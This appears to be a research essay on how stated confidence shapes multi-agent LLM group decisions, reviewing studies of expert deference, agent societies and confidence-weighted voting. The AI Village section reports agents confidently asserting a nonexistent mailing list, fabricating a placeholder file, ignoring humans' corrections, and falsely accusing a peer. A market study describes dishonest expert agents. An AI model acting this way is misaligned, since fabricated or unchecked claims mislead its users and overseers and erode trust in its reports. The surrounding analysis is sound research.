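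Agents may recognize an expert without letting the expert decide. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents problems such as ranking 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. The team discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than that of the expert working alone.

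| Task | Team not told who the expert was | Team told |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving on the moon | 79% | 82% |
| Surviving at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

These averages are imprecise, and only the third task shows a possible benefit from naming the expert. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their best member once they know who it is. In one discussion among the agents, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the moon list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. A teammate praised the expert's points but proposed ranking the unit eighth as a compromise.

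This compromise also explains why larger teams did worse. Suppose the expert ranks an item correctly and everyone else ranks it four places too high. If the team averages its members' rankings, a pair is wrong by two places, a team of four by three, and a team of eight by three and a half. In two of the three tasks, teams did better when the other agents deferred more to the expert and worse when the expert compromised. These are correlations, but they suggest that teams would do better if experts compromised less.

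The agents in these tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Teams of stronger models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on some tasks, made better use of their experts on standard tests. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
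| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

When Pappu and colleagues told teams who the expert was, the largest loss was 24%, and the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The paper reports losses of up to 41.1% even when teams know who the expert is, but that figure compares a team that was not told (28%) with the last column (47.5%). Still, the teams that were told should have come close to the last column by deferring, because the prompt named the agent with the most expertise on each question, normally one that could answer it.

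### Groups that meet again

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the conditions for status. Eighteen agents with lasting identities interacted for 30 rounds in a simulated village, where two families of six and six unrelated agents produced and shared goods. In each round they made speeches, proposed how others should divide their labor, chose their own work, and rated their trust in every other agent from 1 to 5. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely the others' final choices matched its proposals.

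Agents that made more proposals had more authority, with a standardized coefficient of 0.82 when everyone had the same skills and 0.78 when skills differed. The study measured communication by having a language model score the complexity of each speech. These scores had no detectable relationship with authority (coefficients of 0.05 and −0.01), but this doesn't show whether talking more helped.

The finding resembles findings in people. Overconfident people speak up more, and Pulford's students persuaded their partners more often when they suggested an answer first. But in the human studies, observers took such behavior as a sign of competence. The village study measured neither the agents' confidence nor how competent they seemed to others. Its analysis included how much an agent trusted its neighbors, but not how much the neighbors trusted it.

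The correlation between proposals and authority may also have little to do with influence. An agent that proposed nothing to others automatically got an authority score of zero, which builds part of the correlation into the measure. The agents also soon settled into specialized work, so one that proposed that a farmer keep farming would score highly without changing what the farmer did. Having proposals accepted could also have led agents to make more of them. Randomly instructing some agents to make more proposals would help separate these possibilities.

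Authority stayed unequal throughout the simulation, but the agents at the top could have changed. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes shifting hierarchies in groups of 9 to 25 agents, but the sessions lasted only about an hour, too short to tell whether the same agents kept leading. A better design might build on *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which restarts worlds of 50 agents with memory and compares the ties they form with those expected by chance. If an agent rose to the top in most restarts when it sounded confident and in few when it didn't, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

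Agents may not punish a bad record even when they deal with each other repeatedly. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where expert agents sell treatments to consumer agents that can't judge what they need. Repeated interaction did little to restrain dishonest experts because the consumers did not enforce honesty. An overconfident agent might likewise keep its influence if other agents don't penalize its mistakes.

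According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, have registered accounts, earn a reputation score called karma, and appear on a public leaderboard. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that attention became very unequal among accounts within days. It suggests that agents have learned from human text to defer to popular accounts, and that visible vote counts make those accounts more popular.

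*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds that an agent's number of followers correlated more closely with its karma (0.43) than with how often it posted (0.25), and infers that agents prefer accounts with good track records. But karma measures approval rather than accuracy, and followers may cast the votes that raise it. The correlations don't show whether confident accounts gained more karma or followers.

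### Confident errors in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together for months. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they all share a group chat. Tekofsky calls the project's events existence proofs in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, because the project runs only one copy of each model and has no control group.

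In 2025, four of the agents were organizing an event in San Francisco when OpenAI's o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents spent four days searching for the contacts before accepting that the list did not exist, although people in the chat repeatedly told them so. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes o3 as forceful and the others as prone to take statements at face value and save them to memory. A saved claim can keep misleading an agent even if the agent that made it has no standing.

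o3 itself seems to have kept its influence. That November, the agents were assigned to write blogs, but Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, found them spending most of their time fixing software left over from an earlier goal, apparently following o3. Its false claims had not stopped others from following it, though some of these agents had joined later and may not have known about the mailing list. Davis also raises the possibility that they followed o3 because they treat any peer's message as an instruction. The organizers removed o3 after months of false information. Tekofsky reports that newer models, such as GPT-5.2, have not shown the same habits.

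In a later game, a confident accusation succeeded. Twelve agents built a video game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. According to AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, the others voted unanimously to remove GPT-5 for the day, although it was innocent. DeepSeek's certainty may have helped persuade them, but the game encouraged suspicion, and technical problems had already made GPT-5 seem suspiciously quiet.

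Davis also describes a stronger model yielding to a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.5 told the group that it had answered a reader's comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the comment was on its own blog, could not find it there, and announced emphatically that it did not exist. Opus checked, misread the web page, and published an article about having imagined its reply. A reader then pointed out that the reply was real, and Opus passed the correction on to the group. Sonnet's certainty may have led Opus to doubt itself, but Opus also had a confusing page that seemed to confirm the doubt.

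The mistake began when Sonnet lost track of which agent had received the comment. Claude Opus 4.1 made a similar error and wrote its own article in response to the same comment. Agents that confuse one another this way can easily credit or blame the wrong peer, even with memories and months of shared history.

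## What happens to the group's answer when confidence is used to combine opinions

An agent's confidence can change a group's answer without persuading any other agent. The program that runs the agents can collect their stated confidence and use it to choose an answer, even if the agents never see one another's numbers. A majority vote ignores confidence and needs no discussion, so a rule based on confidence is worth using only if it does better.

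### Three rules and one disagreement

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Two choose B with 60% confidence each, and the third chooses A with 95%. The program could let the most confident agent decide, or add up the confidence behind each answer. It could also convert each confidence *c* to log-odds and add those up:

log-odds = ln(c / (1 − c))

Log-odds are 0 at 50% confidence and grow without limit as confidence approaches 100%. They are 2.94 at 95% and 0.405 at 60%.

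| Rule | Support for A | Support for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident agent decides | 95% | 60% | A |
| Summed confidence | 0.95 | 1.20 | B |
| Summed log-odds | 2.94 | 0.81 | A |

As noted earlier, A is right 89% of the time if the agents are well calibrated and their errors are independent. In that case, adding log-odds is the correct way to combine their opinions. But suppose their confidence has nothing to do with accuracy, and each agent is independently right 60% of the time. The chance that B is right is then:

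P(B is right) = (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 60%

Two of the three rules pick A, which is right only 40% of the time. Over many questions, a group of such agents would be right 60% of the time if it always followed its most confident member, and 65% if it took a majority vote.

If independent agents are each right with probability *p*, a two-to-one majority is also right with probability *p*. The dissenter's answer should win only if its extra confidence is strong enough evidence to overcome odds of *p* to 1 − *p* against it. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 for agents that are right 60% of the time and 4 to 1 for agents that are right 80% of the time, so the more accurate the agents are, the more informative their confidence must be to justify overruling a majority. If the two agreeing agents always make the same mistakes, they count as one, and any informative difference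 in confidence that favors the dissenter is enough to overrule them.

Summing the agents' confidence in each answer is a more cautious rule than it appears, because with three agents and a yes-or-no question it amounts to a majority vote. An agent should be at least 50% sure of the answer it prefers, so any two agents who agree have at least as much combined confidence as the third can have alone. The rule also ignores the probability each agent gives to the answer it doesn't prefer. If one agent gives A 95% and the other two each give B 60% and A 40%, the rule picks B, by 1.20 to 0.95. Averaging the full probabilities would pick A, at (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3, or 58%.

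### When every agent exaggerates

Suppose all the agents inflate their confidence in the same way, so that 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The most confident agent is still the most confident, as it would be under any shared rule that keeps confidence levels in the same order. A group that adopts its most confident agent's answer can therefore be badly overconfident and still choose the same answers it would have chosen without the inflation.

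As with Ava and Ben, the harm comes when one agent exaggerates more than its peers. Agents can also exaggerate so much that several report 100%. The program then can't rank those agents by confidence and has to break the tie some other way.

A log-odds vote is more vulnerable because its result can change when all the agents exaggerate. If two agents honestly give B 60% and one gives A 80%, A wins 1.39 to 0.81. After the inflation described above, B wins 2.77 to 2.44, although no agent has learned anything new.

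### An audit of confidence routing

In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), Jiang, Zheng and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States examined a system in which the most confident agent speaks next. They used three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Each turn had three steps.

1. Every agent privately gave the program an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100.
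2. The program gave the turn to the agent with the highest score, or to the first of them if there was a tie.
3. That agent wrote a public message with its reasoning and answer, which the others read before the next turn.

The agents' average stated confidence was 79%, but only 52% of their private answers were right. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.72, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, which suggests the scores could help the program choose between answers. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used the recorded answers to calculate how often other rules would have chosen a right one.

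| Rule for choosing among the private answers | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Most confident agent | 49.7% |
| Most confident agent, ties broken at random | 49.3% |
| Random choice | 49.0% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Summed confidence | 50.1% |
| Rule trained to predict which answers are right | 49.9% |
| Perfect choice whenever any agent was right | 54.9% |

The five simple rules came within 1.1 percentage points of one another because copies of one model usually succeed or fail together. Only 1,184 of 11,122 turns included both a right answer and a wrong one, and on the other turns the choice of rule could not have made a difference.

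The AUROC also overstates how useful the scores were. It compares answers across all the problems, so it rises if agents are surer on easy problems than on hard ones, but the program has to compare answers to the same problem. When a right and a wrong answer to the same problem competed, the right one had the higher confidence only 57% of the time, counting each tie as half. About a third of these comparisons were ties. The trained rule had the same weakness. Its AUROC was 0.81, but its best predictor was how long the discussion had lasted, which is the same for all three agents in a given turn.

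The audit also covered a second model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and multiple-choice questions in biology.

| Agents and questions | AUROC | Most confident agent | Random choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemma, biology | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% | 56.6% |

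With Gemma, following the most confident agent did worse than choosing an answer at random, by 5.6 points in biology and 11.2 points in mathematics. In both sets of biology results, it did worse than random choice even though the AUROC was above 0.5, so an AUROC above 0.5 doesn't show that following the most confident agent will work. The comparison somewhat favors random choice, which picked only among usable answers, while the most confident agent sometimes gave none. Jiang and colleagues report no margins of error for the three added settings.

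On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss agents that won the turn to speak gave a different answer in their public message from the one that had won them the turn 20.4% of the time. On one problem whose answer was 27, the three agents privately answered 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78. The tie rule gave the turn to the agent with the right answer, but its message concluded with 24. The group recovered in the next round. In 62% of all such changes, the new answer did not match any answer the agent could see in the discussion, so the agent had apparently solved the problem again while writing.

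Across all turns, these changes lowered gpt-oss's accuracy on mathematics by 1.7 points but raised accuracy in the other three settings by 0.9 to 12.2 points. Forcing agents to keep their private answers would therefore be a poor general remedy. But with a change of either kind, the confidence score belonged to an answer that the other agents never read.

The discussions may still have helped. The whole system, which could try again after a checker rejected its answer, solved 89% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79% for a single agent revising its own work. However, the whole system processed almost 13 times as much text.

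### Repairing the scale but not the ranking

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy previously observed at that level. Jiang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps stated confidence to observed accuracy with a staircase-shaped curve that never goes down. They fitted it on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the expected calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008, and the Brier score improved by almost a third, to 0.208. The AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.721 to 0.720.

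Suppose answers stated at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, and answers stated at 70% are right 40% of the time. Recalibration changes the 90% to 60% and the 70% to 40%. Each answer's confidence now matches its accuracy, but the ranking of the answers is unchanged, so the program would choose the same agent as before.

The recalibration curve never goes down, so if the 90% answers were right less often than the 70% answers, it could not reverse their order and would give both groups the same value. Something close to this happened with Gemma on mathematics, where higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. After recalibration, the scores clustered around 49%, the share of answers that were right. Calibration was nearly perfect, with an error of 0.001, but the scores were almost useless for choosing between answers.

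Recalibrating confidence does help when someone has to decide whether to accept an answer. If a user accepted every gpt-oss answer with a stated confidence of at least 70%, she would accept 75% of the answers, and 59% of those would be right. If she applied the same cutoff to recalibrated confidence, she would accept 14% of the answers, and 91% of those would be right. Recalibration leaves the ranking of the answers essentially unchanged, but moves the 70% cutoff to the point in that ranking where an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

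Recalibrating all agents with a single curve preserves their order of confidence, but using a separate curve for each can change it. If one model has been right 60% of the time when it said 95%, and another has been right 75% of the time when it said 80%, recalibrating each by its own record makes the second model the more confident one. The Argonne agents were copies of one model, so they had little to gain from separate curves. The strongest case for using confidence comes from groups of different models.

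### Groups of different models

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, built one of the first such groups from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. The models discussed each question for up to three rounds, reading one another's answers, explanations and confidence, and then voted, with each vote weighted by confidence. Because the models nearly always stated high confidence, Chen and colleagues used weights that widened the differences between high ratings. An answer at 100% confidence counted as 1 vote, one in the 90s as 0.8, one in the 80s as 0.5, one between 60% and 80% as 0.3, and anything at 60% or lower as 0.1.

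These weights allow a confident minority to win the vote. In the example with one agent for A at 95% and two for B at 60%, A would now win by 0.8 to 0.2, whereas the majority always wins when confidence is unadjusted. This is an advantage only if the confidence is informative.

The models' confidence seems to have been slightly informative in Chen and colleagues' tests. On 100 yes-or-no commonsense questions, following the most confident model gave 74.7% accuracy, a majority vote 77.1% and a confidence-weighted vote 79.0%, a gain of about two questions over the majority vote. In a related comparison, a vote weighted by unadjusted confidence came within one percentage point of a vote weighted by adjusted confidence. Chen and colleagues also chose their weights by comparing several sets on two of their benchmarks, which probably overstates how well the chosen set performs.

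Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, studied pairs of different models. Each model saw the other's confidence during two rounds of debate, and the final answer came from the more confident model. They measured confidence from token probabilities and from the number a model reported, and tested each measure with and without recalibration. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o mini paired with Microsoft's Phi-4. The recalibrated versions use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve.

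| Questions | Debate without confidence | Token probability | Token probability, recalibrated | Reported number | Reported number, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations (BIGGSM) | 69.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

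In the best version for each set of questions, confidence raised accuracy by three to five points. Recalibration mattered for token probabilities on two of the four sets, and less for reported numbers. On the long calculations, Phi-4 working alone scored 76.0%, higher than every version of the debate.

The academic questions show why recalibration can help two different models. Lin and Hooi looked at cases in which the models gave different answers with different confidence and only one was right. With raw token probabilities, the right model was more confident in 61% of these cases before the debate but in only 27% after the first round. With recalibrated probabilities, it was more confident in 67% before the debate and 57% after the first round. Recalibration also nearly doubled the number of cases before the debate in which the two scores differed, from 212 to 394, so the program could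 use confidence to choose in many disagreements that had been ties.

The comparison with ordinary debate overstates how much confidence helps, however. Two agents that disagree have no majority, so when confidence was unavailable, Lin and Hooi chose between their answers at random, and almost any informative tiebreaker would have done better. The tiebreaker can't explain the whole gain, because each model's own final answers also became more accurate. On the academic questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy after the debate rose from 80.6% to 83.3% when the models received recalibrated token probabilities.

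A later test used a stronger baseline and found no gain. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* reports a rerun of Lin and Hooi's method with pairs of open models on five sets of questions, one of them again drawn from MMLU. Its ordinary debate used the answers of whichever model had done better on a separate set of practice questions, instead of a coin toss. Letting the more confident model decide changed the score by less than one point on every set, sometimes up and sometimes down. Choosing the generally better model apparently worked as well as choosing the one that was more confident on a particular question.

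### Showing agents one another's confidence

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested how agents use confidence scores that don't directly affect the vote. Three copies of a small model debated for three rounds, and a majority vote always decided the answer. The program estimated each agent's confidence from how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. It then either wrote the score into the other agents' prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10, or used it to adjust their attention. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, so the adjustment gave a confident agent's text more influence.

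To see how much a better measure could add, Yoffe and colleagues also tried a perfect one, which gave right answers the highest score and wrong answers the lowest. Scoring this way requires having the correct answers in advance. The table shows average accuracy.

| How agents received the confidence | Mistral-7B, real scores | Mistral-7B, perfect scores | Llama-3-8B, real scores | Llama-3-8B, perfect scores |
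|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% | 53% | 63% | 63% |
| As a number in the prompt | 54% | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Through attention to all agents, including itself | 55% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Real scores, which had an AUROC of about 0.63, added at most two points. The gain grew with the AUROC, but even perfect scores added only four points when they appeared as numbers in the prompt. With perfect scores, an agent could have been right whenever a peer had a score of 10, just by copying that peer. These small models were therefore held back both by poor scores and by their poor use of good ones. Changing their attention worked much better than putting the scores in the prompt.

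Zhu and colleagues tried to solve both problems through training. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, they rewarded small models for right answers and for honest confidence. With the confidence *w* rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence part of the reward is proportional to:

z × ln(w) + (1 − z) × ln(1 − w)

On average, this reward is highest when an agent states its true chance of being right. An agent that is right 70% of the time receives an average of −0.61 per answer if it states 70% and −0.93 if it states 95%, because the heavy penalties for confident errors outweigh the small gains on right answers. The agents received these rewards while reading their peers' answers and scores, so they could also learn how far to trust a peer's confidence.

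Groups of five agents then debated for five rounds. The table averages accuracy over six sets of questions.

| Model | Ordinary debate | Majority vote without debate | Debate after confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 68.5% | 70.9% |

Trained debate beat plain voting by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama, while ordinary debate did worse than voting. Llama's largest gains, 5 and 6 points, were on the two question sets that Zhu and colleagues had not used in training. But the voting agents had no such training, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions. A better way to test the effect of confidence is to compare the trained agents with agents that learned to pick the best of their peers' answers without the confidence reward. When both groups started from a varied set of answers, the reward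 added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that when agents weight their peers by confidence, the expected chance of a right answer rises from round to round. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be right, which is often untrue of untrained agents. It also assumes that each agent tallies the weighted votes correctly, whereas DebUnc's agents largely ignored even perfect scores.

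### One confidence for the whole group

A group's answer also needs a confidence of its own, so that a user can decide whether to rely on it. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* develops a method for two agents that debate for one round. All confidence scores first go through recalibration. The program keeps each agent's initial answer unless the debate has raised that agent's confidence by more than a set amount, a sensible precaution given that confidence tends to rise during discussion anyway. It then combines the two remaining answers. If they agree, it adds their log-odds, which gives:

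group confidence = c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds.

This formula gives two agents that agree at 80% each a group confidence of 94%. That is correct only if their errors are independent, and agents that have read each other's reasoning share many errors. The researchers therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount, chosen to fit questions with known answers. In 118 of 120 settings, the best discount was below 1. The median was 0.65, which would reduce the 94% to 86%. The discount cut the average calibration error nearly in half, from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for reported numbers. Because the discount shrinks every total by the same factor, it doesn't change which answer wins.

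The method improved the group's confidence scores more than its answers. The researchers measured how accuracy rises as a user discards more of the least confident answers. With both kinds of confidence score, the method outperformed the better single agent, ordinary debate, and debate held only after a disagreement on this measure. Its accuracy on all answers ranged from 0.9 points below the better single agent's to 3.4 points above it. The study didn't compare the method with a plain majority vote, which would need at least three agents.

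Pooled confidence can also reveal some of the unanimous wrong answers that debates produce. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B give a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions, then averaged the probabilities. The system keeps every option whose average exceeds a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using questions with known answers, so that the right option is kept at least 95% of the time on similar questions. If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise it refers the question to a person.

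After the last round of debate, the models agreed unanimously on 586 wrong answers, and this test would have referred 81.9% of those answers to a person. Agents that all choose the same option can still differ in how much probability they give the other options, and a majority vote discards that information. Simpler cutoffs on the average probability caught about as many errors, but without the same statistical guarantee. Giving more weight to the more confident agents made little difference, so the benefit came from measuring the group's remaining doubt.

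*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks pooled confidence against the group's track record. The program finds past debates in which the leading answer had a similar average probability and a similar lead over the runner-up, and looks up how often the group was right. It subtracts one allowance for differences between those debates and the new one and another for chance, and acts only if the result is above a required level. With 512 similar debates and the paper's settings, the allowance for chance alone is nearly 8 percentage points, so the program needs a large record before it will act on a group's answer. It acted in up to 84% of cases on easier sets of questions, but left most decisions to people on the hardest.

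### When to show, hide or weight confidence

Weighting votes by confidence can help only if the agents disagree, at least one of them is right, and the right one tends to be more confident than the others on that question. A developer can check this by comparing the confidence rule with a majority vote on past questions with known answers where the agents disagreed. Jiang and colleagues recommend such direct comparisons over a pooled AUROC. The check has to use the same models and the same kind of question, because results for one model didn't carry over to another. If the agents use different models, each model needs its own recalibration first.

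A better voting rule can't help when no agent has the right answer, but starting with more varied answers can. Zhu and colleagues collected ten answers and started each debate with the five that differed most. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

Showing agents one another's confidence makes sense if the scores are informative and the agents can use them. Zhu's agents were trained to use the scores, and Lin and Hooi's prompts told the models to pay special attention to them and to examine low-confidence answers more closely. Without such training or instructions, DebUnc's small models gained little. Showing uninformative scores is also risky, because an agent that responds to them may follow a peer that is wrong.

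When the scores are untested, or the agents have no practice in using them, it is safer to hide them from the agents and let the program use them after recalibration. The program can collect them before the discussion starts, so that they are independent of what the other agents say. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* comes closest to testing this. Its agents exchanged their reasoning, but only the program used their confidence. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, this method stayed within about half a point of the better single agent. The rerun of Lin and Hooi's method, in which agents see the scores, fell about five points below it. But the program with hidden scores could also restore an agent's original answer after a bad debate, which may account for most of the difference.
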